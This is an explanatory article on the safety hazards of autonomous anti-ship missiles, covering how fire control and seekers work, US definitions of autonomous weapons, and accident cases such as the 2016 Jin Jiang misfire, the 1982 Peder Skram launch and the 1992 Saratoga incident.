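# Safety hazards of autonomous anti-ship missiles: unintended launch, misidentification and fratricide

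## How an anti-ship missile is launched and which steps are automated

Warships, submarines, aircraft and coastal launchers can fire guided anti-ship missiles, usually at targets well beyond the crew's sight. The missile flies most of the way using its own navigation, then switches on a seeker, a sensor in its nose that finds the ship and tracks it until impact. Missiles that work this way have been in service since the early 1960s, and dozens of navies own them.

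Accidents with anti-ship missiles are roughly of two kinds. Either a missile launches when no authorised person meant to fire it, as happened on a Taiwanese warship in 2016, or a crew fires on purpose and the missile goes towards an ally, a neutral or a civilian. Machines carry out many of the steps in both cases, and human supervision can help only at steps where a person can still act.

The American Harpoon is a convenient example because it is common and well documented. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, says development began in 1965 and the missile entered service in 1977. According to Boeing's *Harpoon Product Card*, more than 600 ships and 180 submarines carry it.

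### Before launch

Fire control means the sensors, software, switches and people that assign a weapon to a target and release it. On a warship, most of these people sit in one room, the combat information centre. Their work has six steps: detect, track, classify, identify, authorise and launch.

The Earth's curvature limits how far away a ship's radar can detect another ship. A common approximation puts the radar horizon, in kilometres, at 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights in metres of the radar antenna and the target. For an antenna 20 metres up and a target ship 20 metres tall, this gives about 37 kilometres. *Harpoon*, by the US Navy's air systems command (NAVAIR), describes the Harpoon missile as an over-the-horizon weapon. The firing ship's own radar normally can't detect a target ship 100 kilometres away, so the ship relies on a helicopter crew, a patrol aircraft,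 another ship, or an operator whose receiver picks up the target's own radar signals to find it.

Software does most of the tracking. The combat system links successive detections into a track, which appears on the display as a moving point with a number, a course and a speed. Operators correct the software's errors, such as splitting one ship into two tracks or swapping the numbers of two ships that pass close together. Ships and aircraft in a group also share tracks over radio data links. A crew can therefore fire at a contact that none of its own sensors has detected, and the shared track includes any label another crew gave that contact, right or wrong.

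Classifying a contact means deciding what it is, such as a frigate, tanker or fishing boat, while identifying it means deciding whose it is. Software helps with both by comparing the contact's radar signals with a stored library or its course with known shipping lanes, and an operator weighs the suggestion and sets the label. Operators can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly military aircraft and ships answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that the contact is friendly, but no answer is poor evidence that it is an enemy, because it may be a neutral without the equipment or a friend with a broken set.

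The commander or a delegated officer then authorises or refuses the attack, after judging the target's label, the rules of engagement and the danger to other shipping. Software draws up the plan that the officer approves. Boeing, for example, lists a command and launch system for engagement planning and launch control among Harpoon's components. When an operator gives the launch command, software passes the target data to the missile, checks the interlocks (physical or software barriers that block launch until a stated condition is met) and starts the firing sequence. The crew may still be able to cancel the launch until the missile ignites.

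### After launch

Human control of a typical fire-and-forget missile, one that needs no further help from whoever fired it, ends at ignition. *Harpoon Missile*, by MINDEF Singapore, puts Harpoon in this class. According to *Harpoon Antiship Cruise*, an extract from a US Navy training manual, an onboard computer keeps the missile on a programmed low path. The path leads to the target location calculated by the firing ship or aircraft, and the seeker activates at a preset distance from the expected position, according to *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, a reference page on US missile types.

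The seeker has to search because the target has moved. MINDEF Singapore gives Harpoon's speed as 240 metres per second, so a shot at 100 kilometres takes about seven minutes. A ship making 20 knots covers about 4.3 kilometres in that time. If the crew cannot predict its course, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 58 square kilometres. If the last sighting was already ten minutes old at launch, the circle grows to about 340 square kilometres. Crews usually have some idea of a target's course, so these areas are upper limits for a ship at that speed, but they show how other vessels can end up inside the area that the seeker covers.

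Lock-on occurs when the seeker selects one echo and steers the missile toward it. A simple radar seeker measures an echo's strength, distance and direction, none of which identifies a ship's nationality. A large ferry can return as strong an echo as a destroyer. According to the training manual, Harpoon can also home passively when jammed, but the source of a signal is no better proof of nationality unless someone has checked it beforehand.

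Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for US policy on autonomous weapons, made the same point about missiles that home on enemy radars in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires such a missile believing that a radar is a legitimate target, and no one supervises the missile between launch and the moment its seeker finds a radar, which might be on the roof of a school. An anti-ship missile has the same gap between the pilot's judgment and the seeker's detection, and it could find a ferry or fishing boat instead of the intended target.

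Navies accept this gap because the ship or aircraft that has fired is free to deal with other threats, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) account of Harpoon. Some other missiles can take further instructions in flight, so the last chance to intervene comes after launch, provided that the radio link holds and somebody has learned something new since firing.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

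US policy mostly does not classify a missile that searches for its target as an autonomous weapon. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023) provides the definitions that people usually cite. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

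The Congressional Research Service, in *Defense Primer* (2026), matches these categories to the popular shorthand of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Applied to weapons at sea, the scheme looks like this:

| Category | Who selects the target | What a person can do once the weapon is active | Shorthand | Example at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Depends on the weapon; nothing, for a fire-and-forget missile after launch | In the loop | A missile that a crew fires at one chosen frigate |
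| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch and stop it | On the loop | A defensive gun in automatic mode with an operator at the console |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Nothing, by design | Out of the loop | A missile that searches an area for any ship of a given type |

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a little misleading because they refer to target selection, which for a fire-and-forget missile is over before launch. A crew "in the loop" of such a missile therefore has less control over it in flight than a crew "on the loop" of a defensive gun has over the gun. The Congressional Research Service also separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones, whereas under the directive they are a kind of autonomous weapon.

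Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous only if crews rely on tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability" that nothing except the selected target is in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it can sense, when the seeker switches on. The category therefore depends on how well the crew has located the target and what other traffic is nearby. The department accepts a particular flotilla as a "specific target group" but not a general class or model of target. The same missile would therefore seem to be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a flotilla they have located, but autonomous when they send it to find any ship of a certain class.

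The definition also depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do. A missile that strikes a ferry by mistake is still a semi-autonomous weapon, so the label does not guarantee what a missile will hit. Outsiders also cannot always apply the definition. Tom Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, told a British parliamentary committee in April 2023 that open sources generally cannot establish whether a system is autonomous, because outsiders cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike (*Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). He was drawing on his own catalogues of air defences and loitering munitions.

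These definitions may change soon. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No update had appeared by the end of September, according to *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), RTVI's Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, argues that the update should tighten the terms because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous".

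### Three hazards in one invented engagement

Suppose a frigate is looking for an enemy corvette about 100 kilometres away. An allied frigate and a neutral container ship are in the same waters. The first frigate's crew could have any of three accidents that day.

An unintended launch is a failure at the launch step. It can happen when a crew uses the fire-control consoles to rehearse an attack while the launchers hold live missiles. If someone has left a console in the wrong mode and the interlock that should block the launch is not working, a missile can fire. The crew has not misidentified a ship, because it was not choosing a real target. However, the missile's seeker will still switch on and search, and may find a ship.

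At noon a helicopter crew reports a large contact near the corvette's last known position. The contact does not answer an IFF query, an operator labels it hostile, and the commander authorises an attack, but it is actually the container ship. This is misidentification, which means taking a friendly, neutral or civilian contact for an enemy. The error arises at the identify step, and every later step works as designed.

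In the evening the crew finds the real corvette, labels it correctly and fires. During the missile's seven-minute flight, the allied frigate crosses the search area and the seeker locks on to it. This is fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The error here arises at the search and lock-on steps, since no operator mistook the frigate for an enemy ship.

Unintended launch, misidentification and fratricide can overlap because they describe, respectively, how the weapon was launched, what the crew believed, and who was hit. If a missile launched by accident struck an ally, for example, the accident would be both an unintended launch and a fratricide. The Department of Defense uses a broader term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. An accidentally launched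 missile that fell into empty sea would be an unintended launch but not an unintended engagement.

Each accident calls for a different safeguard. A working interlock would have stopped the morning launch, but it would not have helped at noon, when everyone meant to fire. Better identification would have saved the container ship. Neither safeguard would have helped in the evening, when the ally's safety depended on the crew knowing where friendly ships were about to be, or on someone being able to redirect the missile in flight.

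### Why air defence belongs to the same problem

Crews also have to defend their ships against anti-ship missiles, working from the same room with the same shared tracks and IFF queries but in much less time. For a missile flying 5 metres above the waves and an antenna at 20 metres, the horizon formula gives a maximum detection range of about 28 kilometres. At Harpoon's speed, the missile covers that distance in a little under two minutes, during which the crew has to detect it, decide what it is and shoot.

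This is why navies automated close-in defence early. Watts told the committee that Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that many navies carry as a last defence, can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once an operator has put it in automatic mode. The US directive exempts such defences from its senior review if a person supervises them. Supervision is not a complete safeguard, however. Watts described air-defence operators who had gone from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it, and who sometimes appeared to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was choosing its targets.

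An aircraft that flies low and fast towards a ship can look much like a missile on a radar display, and crews have shot at friendly aircraft that they took for incoming anti-ship missiles. They fired air-defence missiles in those cases, but the error began with a mislabelled track, as did the noon accident with the container ship.

### What is old and what is new

Automation after launch is decades old. Sweden had a fire-and-forget anti-ship missile with its own radar seeker in service in 1962. Horowitz told Schneider that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and that these mostly follow fixed rules, the "good old-fashioned" kind of AI. An objection to every weapon that finds its own way to a target would therefore apply to much of what navies already carry.

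A newer automated step is target recognition by software. Horowitz described a weapon that flies to an area and runs an image classifier, a program trained on pictures of, in his example, Russian tanks. It checks one object after another until something matches. A seeker that can tell one type of ship from another does part of the identification after launch, when older seekers had only an echo to use. In the invented engagement, this might have saved the allied frigate if the software had rejected it as the wrong type. It might also encourage a commander to fire with a vaguer idea of where the target is, and then no person would be there to catch a wrong match by the software.

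Software is also doing more of the work before launch. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the programs that fuse sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike are now a weapon system in themselves. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV, says that US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 foresees a move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns possible future systems and the official was describing current ones.

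Navies are also putting missiles on uncrewed vessels, and the person who authorises a shot may be far away, connected by a radio link. On a crewed frigate, a sailor might notice that a launcher has power during a drill, or look out and see a fishing boat where the display shows a warship. On an uncrewed vessel, these checks happen only if sensors and software perform them.

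## Accident reports of missiles launched without intent

All five accidents in this section happened outside combat. One crew was rehearsing for an inspection, two were testing their missile systems, one was in a night drill and one was preparing to move a launcher by road. Warships spend far more time on this kind of work than on combat, often with live missiles in the launchers.

### Taiwan, 2016: how the missile left the ship

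The Taiwanese launch of 1 July 2016 has the fullest public record. Prosecutors and the defence ministry reported within two months. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials, later published an investigation report and an impeachment text that give the times of most steps in the incident.

That morning the corvette Jin Jiang was docked in Kaohsiung with four Taiwanese-made supersonic anti-ship missiles, the Hsiung Feng III. Inspectors were due at 8.30 for the ship's yearly evaluation, and the crew was preparing the missile system for inspection.

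Several safeguards were meant to keep a practice run from becoming a real launch. Each missile needs a fire plug, a connector that carries the launch order to it. Sailors can also fit a simulator, which receives the launch order and keeps the missile from firing. The console has a training mode and a combat mode for live firing. The maintenance rules required two people at circuit tests, and a supervisor present if the crew had to plug in a live missile.

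The crew removed these barriers one by one. At about 6.20 a petty officer and a colleague fitted simulators to missiles 1 and 2. The ship had only two simulators, so missiles 3 and 4 stayed live. The captain then took all five of the ship's fire plugs out of a safe and gave them to the weapons officer, and nobody signed for them. The chief petty officer in charge of fire control asked for four, because he believed the inspectors wanted to see the whole system ready, including the live missiles. Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports that the navy's chief of staff, Vice Admiral Mei Chia-shu, told reporters the chief petty officer should have asked for two plugs and the weapons officer should have given him two.

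A fault in the console display nearly undid the mistake, because the chief told a sailor to remove the plugs while he repaired the display. The sailor put them down in the radar room, where the petty officer saw four loose plugs and reconnected them all.

Soon after eight, the chief fitted a panel borrowed from another ship. He tested the circuits in combat mode and found them normal. He then told the petty officer to enter two simulated targets and left for five to seven minutes to report the repair and get a drink of water. The captain had already left for a meeting.

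The petty officer, alone at the console, decided to practise and chose an attack in which two missiles arrive together. The software assigned missiles 1 and 3. He then pressed "allow launch", "launch missile" and "confirm", according to the prosecutors' statement in AFP's *'Missile practice' caused deadly Taiwan misfire* (2016). Missile 3 left the ship at 8.15, before he pressed "cancel".

The petty officer probably meant to press the launch controls but thought they would do nothing. Mei said he had accidentally hit the launch button, but a launch required pressing three controls in the right order, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Engineers call this a mode error, an action that is right in one state of the machine and wrong in another. The console's design made the error easier. After a restart, it returns to its previous mode, and combat mode is used both for live firing and for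 circuit tests with a simulator, so a crew preparing for an inspection has a legitimate reason to be in it. However, the screen showed missile 3 as live and ready to launch, and the first rule on a safety card hanging on the console was to leave the plugs off during tests unless the crew intended to fire.

According to the ministry's report, as summarised in Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016), the chief set the system to combat mode himself, but the district court found that he had failed to notice which mode it was in. Either way, he left a junior colleague alone with a console that could launch a missile.

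The petty officer's order went to two missiles, but only one launched. Central News Agency reported that the simulator on missile 1 stopped it from launching. Both missiles had the same operator, console and wrong mode, so the comparison is unusually clean for an accident. The simulator prevented a second launch after every person and procedure upstream of it had failed.

### What the investigators found behind the errors

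Drawing extra plugs was an old habit. The Control Yuan compared the twelve ships of the class and found that the crews of ten drew two plugs for their inspections, while those of Jin Jiang and one other ship drew four or five. Crew members from both ships testified that they had connected live missiles at earlier inspections and that no inspector had objected. One inspector insisted that he always made crews disconnect live missiles. The investigators did not believe him, partly because the sailors on the second ship had nothing to gain by confessing to a breach.

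The inspectors' scoring sheets had encouraged the habit. Until 2013, the sheets stated that crews should test the missile system with the simulator and in training mode, but later versions required only that the system and its accessories pass a transmission test. The navy had also been fitting these missiles to the class since 2010 without writing a drill manual for them.

The petty officer had slept for about four hours. Jin Jiang should not have been scheduled for inspection, because its captain had been in command for less than the required three months. A staff officer had noticed this and removed the ship from the inspection list, but headquarters then sent out a list that still included it.

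Supervision was also weaker than the rules suggested. Several officers told the investigators that they did not really understand the missile system. One said that an officer's job was to take the ship out and bring it back, and that the chiefs knew the weapons. The head of the navy admitted that the service had come to rely too heavily on petty officers. Requiring an officer to watch a live test does little good if the officer cannot tell whether the console is safe.

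The bodies that made these findings had to decide whom to discipline, and almost any ship would show some broken rules under that much scrutiny. Lack of sleep may have contributed, but nobody can say how much. The plugs, the mode and the missing simulator are more clearly causes, because the missile could not have launched if any one of them had been set up correctly.

### Two minutes of automatic flight

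After 8.15 nobody on board could affect what happened. The missile flew about 74 kilometres in about two minutes, or roughly 620 metres per second, two and a half times the speed of a Harpoon. It reached waters near the Penghu islands, where the petty officer had placed his practice target. There its seeker searched by itself and locked on to a Taiwanese fishing boat, the Hsiang Li Sheng. The missile went through the boat, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring his son and two migrant workers.

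The warhead did not explode because, according to the ministry, a fishing boat is too light to set off a fuse meant for warships (Taipei Times, *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies*, 2016). The ministry also said that the navy fits a self-destruct mechanism only for formal exercises, so nobody could destroy the missile in flight after the accidental launch.

Human errors caused the launch, and the practice coordinates determined where the missile flew. Its seeker, working as designed, then found the fishing boat and guided the missile into it, with fatal results. No person misidentified the boat, because no one looked at it. Had the missile flown to the same coordinates without searching, it would most likely have fallen into the sea, since a fishing boat occupies a tiny part of the area a seeker covers.

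In 2017 the district court sentenced the petty officer to 18 months in prison, the chief to two years and the weapons officer to 14 months, according to Taipei Times' *Three jailed for deadly missile blunder* (2017). The judge gave the chief the longest term because he considered the chief's negligence worse and the chief denied any wrongdoing. Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018) reported that an appeal court upheld two of the sentences and reduced the third. Within a month of the accident the navy had issued the missing drill instructions, which barred crews from using a fire plug without a simulator during practice. Mei also promised a redesign of the missile system to prevent accidental launches. Navy Command Headquarters (2018) said that it had made 1 July its yearly review day.

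### Peder Skram, 1982: a launch with the key in a safe

A former corvette commander blamed the Taiwanese accident on careless handling of the launch key, but the ministry replied that the Hsiung Feng III has no launch key. On the Danish frigate Peder Skram, the key to the Harpoon system was in the captain's safe when a missile launched unintentionally on 6 September 1982.

The main account in English is Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas*. Balsved runs a Danish naval history website, drew on the reports of both official inquiries, and plainly thinks the officer they blamed was a scapegoat. The frigate was sailing from Aarhus to a NATO exercise in the Baltic. Commander Henning Olsen, the navy's leading expert on the missile, had replaced several parts and was running the final functional tests when, at 11.28, a Harpoon left its canister just in front of the bridge.

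The missile flew low past several merchant ships and a full car ferry, cut some power lines and exploded among trees in an area of weekend cottages at Lumsaas, 34 kilometres away. The blast destroyed four cottages and damaged about 130 others. It injured nobody, although a retired couple were at home about a hundred metres away. Balsved says the flight lasted four minutes, but a Harpoon covers 34 kilometres in about two and a half, so either his time or his distance is probably wrong.

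The missile came down before its seeker had started to search, which may have saved the ferry. Unlike the Taiwanese missile, it could not lock onto a ship, and the damage depended on where it hit the ground.

The day after the launch, the Naval Judge Advocate told Olsen that technical failures had caused it and that he was not responsible. Six days later, the head of the Naval Material Command, which had brought Harpoon into Danish service, attributed it to human error. A court of inquiry agreed in October 1983, finding that Olsen had departed from the manual, tested the system superficially and failed to react to the indications on the control panel. It called this an obvious dereliction of duty. Olsen admitted that he might have ignored some blinking lights that should have made him stop, but pointed out that, according to the manual, no missile could launch unless someone had put the key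 in the panel and turned it.

Public criticism led to a second court, which reported in July 1984. It still held Olsen at fault, though according to Balsved it reduced the charges against him to almost nothing. It found no basis for prosecuting anyone else, because the time limit had run out, so Olsen remained the only person charged. The Danish government then claimed compensation from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which settled for the amount the government had paid to the cottage owners.

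Both explanations can be right. Olsen may well have tested carelessly, but if the key was in the safe, the interlock did not work as the manual described. An interlock is meant to guard against carelessness, so carelessness cannot fully explain its failure. The settlement is consistent with this reading but does not prove it, since companies often settle without accepting blame. Balsved also suspects a commercial motive for the finding of human error, but his evidence is mostly the timing, as NATO navies were then choosing between Harpoon and the French Exocet.

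On 14 July 1981, about a year before the Danish accident, the American destroyer Coontz accidentally launched a Harpoon in the Caribbean during a very similar test. The missile disappeared over the horizon and nobody reported any damage. McDonnell Douglas then warned the US Navy that a launch was possible if crews did not follow the test procedures exactly. The Danish navy did not hear of this warning and did not change its procedures. After its own accident, it disconnected the cables of all its Harpoon systems.

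### Niels Juel, 2024: a launch that did not happen

Denmark had another Harpoon scare on 4 April 2024. The frigate Niels Juel was in harbour at Korsør, near the end of a naval exercise, when its crew carried out a compulsory test of the missile system. The test activated the booster, the solid-fuel rocket that launches the missile from its tube, and the crew could not deactivate it. The armed forces warned that the missile might launch and fly several kilometres.

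The danger area extended 5 to 7 kilometres south-west of the base and up to 1,000 metres in altitude, according to TWZ's *Harpoon Missile Malfunction On Danish Frigate Closes Part Of Baltic Strait*. It included part of the Great Belt, one of the main routes into the Baltic. The authorities closed the airspace and asked ships to wait or anchor. Because the test had involved only the booster, they did not expect the main engine to start or the warhead to explode, so they sized the area for a short flight. With its main engine running, the missile could have flown about 75 nautical miles.

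Specialists spent the afternoon determining whether the booster was armed or the crew was seeing an electronic error message. The Maritime Executive's *Busy Shipping Lane off Denmark Closed Due to Malfunctioning Harpoon Missile* (2024) reported that they concluded the booster was not armed and the missile could not launch. The strait reopened at eight that evening. The danger had therefore been small, and the indication was most likely false. Closing the strait was still sensible, since nobody could have known this at noon. The crew of the Jin Jiang also did not know what state their weapon was in, but their missile was live and they believed it was harmless.

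### Saratoga, 1992: an order with two meanings

Around midnight on 1 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Aegean, the American aircraft carrier Saratoga accidentally fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, about three miles away. Sea Sparrows are air-defence missiles that ships carry mainly for use against incoming missiles, though crews can also use them against small attack craft.

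No missile firing was due until the following week. The first explanation, reported in The Independent's *Human error blamed for US friendly fire tragedy* (1992), was a routine computer check during a change of watch. Pentagon sources later said in the Los Angeles Times' *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say* that officers had woken the crew for a drill, and that at least some of the sailors thought the ship was under attack. *Lest We Forget* (Yaylali, 2013) quotes a longer description, according to which nobody had told certain members of the missile team that it was a drill. The operator who assigned the targets ordered the others to "arm and tune". To the console operators this meant preparing the missiles for a real shot, but the officers running the drill did not realise it.

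A lessons-learned sheet whose details match this accident, the Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, shows how so many people missed the confusion. The operators in the missile mount did not know which ships they were tracking, and over the ship's communication system they could talk only to the man assigning the targets. He asked the weapons coordinator for permission to arm and tune, the coordinator asked the tactical action officer, and the officer's approval came back down the same chain, all within a minute or two. The authorisation followed the procedure, but the officer was approving part of a drill while the operators were getting ready to fire.

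The attack killed five Turkish sailors, including the destroyer's captain, and injured 15. Accounts differ on whether one or both missiles hit. Sea Sparrow has a self-destruct feature meant to protect friendly ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error* (1992), but it did not protect the Muavenet. Even at the speed of sound, a missile crosses three miles in about 15 seconds, so there was hardly any time to recognise the mistake and act.

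The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Restricts Missile System* (1992) reported that the US Navy responded by removing certain parts needed for firing from its Sea Sparrow systems, except on ships whose commanders thought they needed them for self-defence. About 300 Turkish sailors later sued the United States. Judge Black, writing for a US appeals court, held that the case raised a political question that courts cannot decide, so no trial tested the navy's account.

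### BrahMos, 2022: connectors left in place

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile crashed near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu and damaged civilian property. BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India also uses against ships, but this one came from an air force launcher on land. Pakistan said the missile crossed the border at 40,000 feet and endangered civil aircraft, according to The News International's *India sacks air force officers for firing missile into Pakistan*.

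India first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*. In August 2022 the government dismissed three air force officers after its inquiry found that the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to a junction box when their mobile launcher was about to join a road convoy. Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan* cites a court filing in which the air force said the convoy commander should have made sure the connectors were detached. The connectors seem to have worked like the Taiwanese fire plugs, allowing a launch command to reach the missile when they were attached.

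A person or a system still had to give that command. The air force told the Delhi High Court that the launcher's commander had committed "an unsafe act of launching the Combat Missile" and that the crew knew about the connectors but failed to stop him. It is unclear from this phrase what he thought he was doing. One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, is challenging his dismissal and says he was in no position to prevent the launch. In the headline of The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), he complains of "blatant gaps and ambiguities". Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and rejected India's attempt to close the matter. The public account rests largely on what one party to a lawsuit chose to file.

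The misfired BrahMos missile killed nobody, but it crossed the border from India into Pakistan, and both states have nuclear weapons. The Indian government's lawyer said in court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation*.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Activity under way | Barrier that failed | Did a person press fire? | What could have stopped the missile in flight | Harm |
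|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peder Skram, Denmark, 1982 | Functional test after repairs | Launch key, which was in a safe | Disputed; the inquiries blamed the tester's handling | Nothing the crew could use | Four cottages destroyed, about 130 damaged |
| Saratoga, United States, 1992 (air-defence missiles) | Night drill | Shared wording, and knowledge that it was a drill | Yes, on an order that some operators took as real | A self-destruct feature, which did not prevent the hit | Five dead, 15 injured |
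| Jin Jiang, Taiwan, 2016 | Rehearsal before an inspection | Fire plugs, training mode, supervision | Yes, three confirmations, as practice | Nothing; no self-destruct fitted | One dead, three injured |
| BrahMos, India, 2022 | Preparing a launcher for a road move | Combat connectors | Yes, according to the air force | Unclear; it flew on into Pakistan | Damaged property and a diplomatic crisis |
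| Niels Juel, Denmark, 2024 | Compulsory system test | Probably none; the crew could not confirm that the booster was safe | No | No flight took place | Strait and airspace closed for hours |

If the Indian air force is right, a person gave the command in three of the four launches. Keeping a human in the loop did not prevent these launches because the people involved were wrong about the state of the weapon or the meaning of an order. A second person would have helped only by recognizing the mistake. The chief on the Jin Jiang might well have stopped the practice run had he stayed, though he had also ordered the live missiles plugged in. On the Saratoga, several people took part and none caught the error.

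Physical barriers have a somewhat better record. The simulator on the Jin Jiang stopped a missile after every other safeguard had failed. Removing the connectors also works, but crews have reasons to refit them for tests and inspections. The Peder Skram is an exception, because its missile launched even though the crew had not bypassed the barrier.

The official causes deserve some caution. Denmark and India both first blamed a technical fault and later human error. In both countries, the organisation that reached the second conclusion also owned the equipment and employed the people it blamed. Human error may still be the right explanation, but an organisation that would rather dismiss an officer than withdraw a weapon has a reason to prefer it.

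### Why the cases do not give a rate

Unintended launches are probably very rare, but case reports cannot show how rare, because hardly anyone outside a navy hears about the launches that a barrier prevented. For example, the Taiwanese inquiry found that Jin Jiang and the other ship had drawn extra plugs for at least five earlier inspections, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and by their crews' accounts had connected live missiles. Nothing launched, so nobody wrote a report, and the practice became public only because a later rehearsal killed someone. Even a real launch can remain little known if the missile falls into empty sea. The Danish navy had not heard about the Coontz, although it used the same missile and belonged to the same alliance.

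The number of opportunities for an unintended launch is also missing. Balsved says Olsen had tested Harpoons hundreds of times, but no navy publishes how many tests and drills its crews carry out with live missiles connected. Without that figure, five cases in 42 years could come from a very safe activity or from a fairly dangerous one that crews seldom perform.

Even a complete count of accidents would leave a wide range of possible accident rates. After the Saratoga accident, the US Navy said it had used Sea Sparrow for more than 17 years without any known mishap of this kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths*. Dozens of its ships carried the system. If the average was 50 ships, the record is one accident in 850 ship-years. The usual 95 per cent interval for a single event runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 expected events, so the true rate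 could be anything from one accident in about 150 ship-years to one in about 34,000.

Engineers can instead estimate a rate by multiplying the failure probabilities of the barriers, but this assumes that the barriers fail independently. On the Jin Jiang, the same misunderstanding about the inspection led the crew to put plugs on the live missiles and leave the console in combat mode. A weapon safety board can still learn from these cases which barriers crews tend to defeat, and in what circumstances. To estimate a rate, it would need the navy's own records of tests, drills and near misses.

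## Accident reports of anti-ship missiles that hit the wrong ship

A missile fired on purpose can still hit the wrong ship. Sometimes the attackers choose the wrong target, for example because they rely on an outdated record of who owns a tanker, and the missile hits the ship they selected. In other cases they select the ship they intend to attack, but the seeker homes on a different one. Better intelligence can prevent the first error, but it doesn't help a seeker distinguish the target from another ship nearby.

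In the four cases below, the seeker almost certainly homed on a ship other than the target. A government or a military spokesman confirmed each strike, but the explanations are less certain.

| Ship hit | Date and place | Who fired | Intended target | Deaths on the ship hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Conveyor, British container ship with military cargo | 25 May 1982, near the Falkland Islands | Two Argentine navy jets | A British aircraft carrier | 12 |
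| Jagvivek, Indian freighter | 12 December 1988, near Hawaii | A US Navy jet | A hulk used for target practice | 1 |
| Moonlight, Cambodian-flagged merchant ship | 14 July 2006, off Lebanon | Hezbollah, from the coast | The Israeli corvette Hanit | None reported |
| Konarak, Iranian navy support ship | 10 May 2020, Gulf of Oman | The Iranian frigate Jamaran | A practice target | 19 |

### Exercises in waters that were not empty

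Navies protect other ships during live firings mainly by keeping them away. This failed in 1988 on the US Navy's Pacific Missile Range, a practice area of several thousand square miles near Hawaii. A fighter from the aircraft carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon without an explosive warhead at a target hulk. The missile instead hit the Jagvivek, a 550-foot freighter bound for Singapore. It tore into the superstructure near the radio room and killed a crewman.

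The fighter had fired close enough to the freighter's path for the missile's seeker to home in on the freighter, according to a Navy statement in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988). The Navy did not say how far the freighter was from the intended target. A spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) that the pilot had launched from beyond visual range of both ships. The pilot therefore depended on others to know that the water was clear.

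The Navy had announced the firing four days earlier and broadcast radio warnings at certain times of day. The spokesman said crews normally search the area thoroughly for ships and aircraft before firing, and he would find it "difficult to believe" they had not done so this time. If they did search, they overlooked a large ship or misjudged where it was going.

The freighter's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said the range staff had given him a course and had told him, 40 minutes before the impact, that he was clear of the danger area. The Navy said he was in restricted waters. Both may be right, because the area that the staff considered dangerous for one shot was probably smaller than the whole closed range. The freighter could also have moved into danger after the staff called, since a ship making 15 knots covers 10 nautical miles in 40 minutes.

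Both newspapers published within two days, before the Navy had finished investigating, so nobody had yet tested either version. If the captain was right, the range staff knew about the ship and the launch went ahead anyway. An abort command would have been a weak substitute for holding fire, because someone would have had to notice that the missile was heading for the freighter during a flight that, by the spokesman's figures for range and speed, lasted less than six minutes.

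In the Iranian accident, both ships were taking part in the same exercise. The 47-metre Konarak placed a practice target, and the Jamaran then fired a Noor, an Iranian version of the Chinese C-802 anti-ship missile. The missile locked on to the Konarak instead of the target, according to Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020). State television said that the Konarak had not put enough distance between itself and the target, according to DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020). The accident killed 19 people and injured 15. DW gives the Konarak's usual crew as 20, so more people than usual must have been on board.

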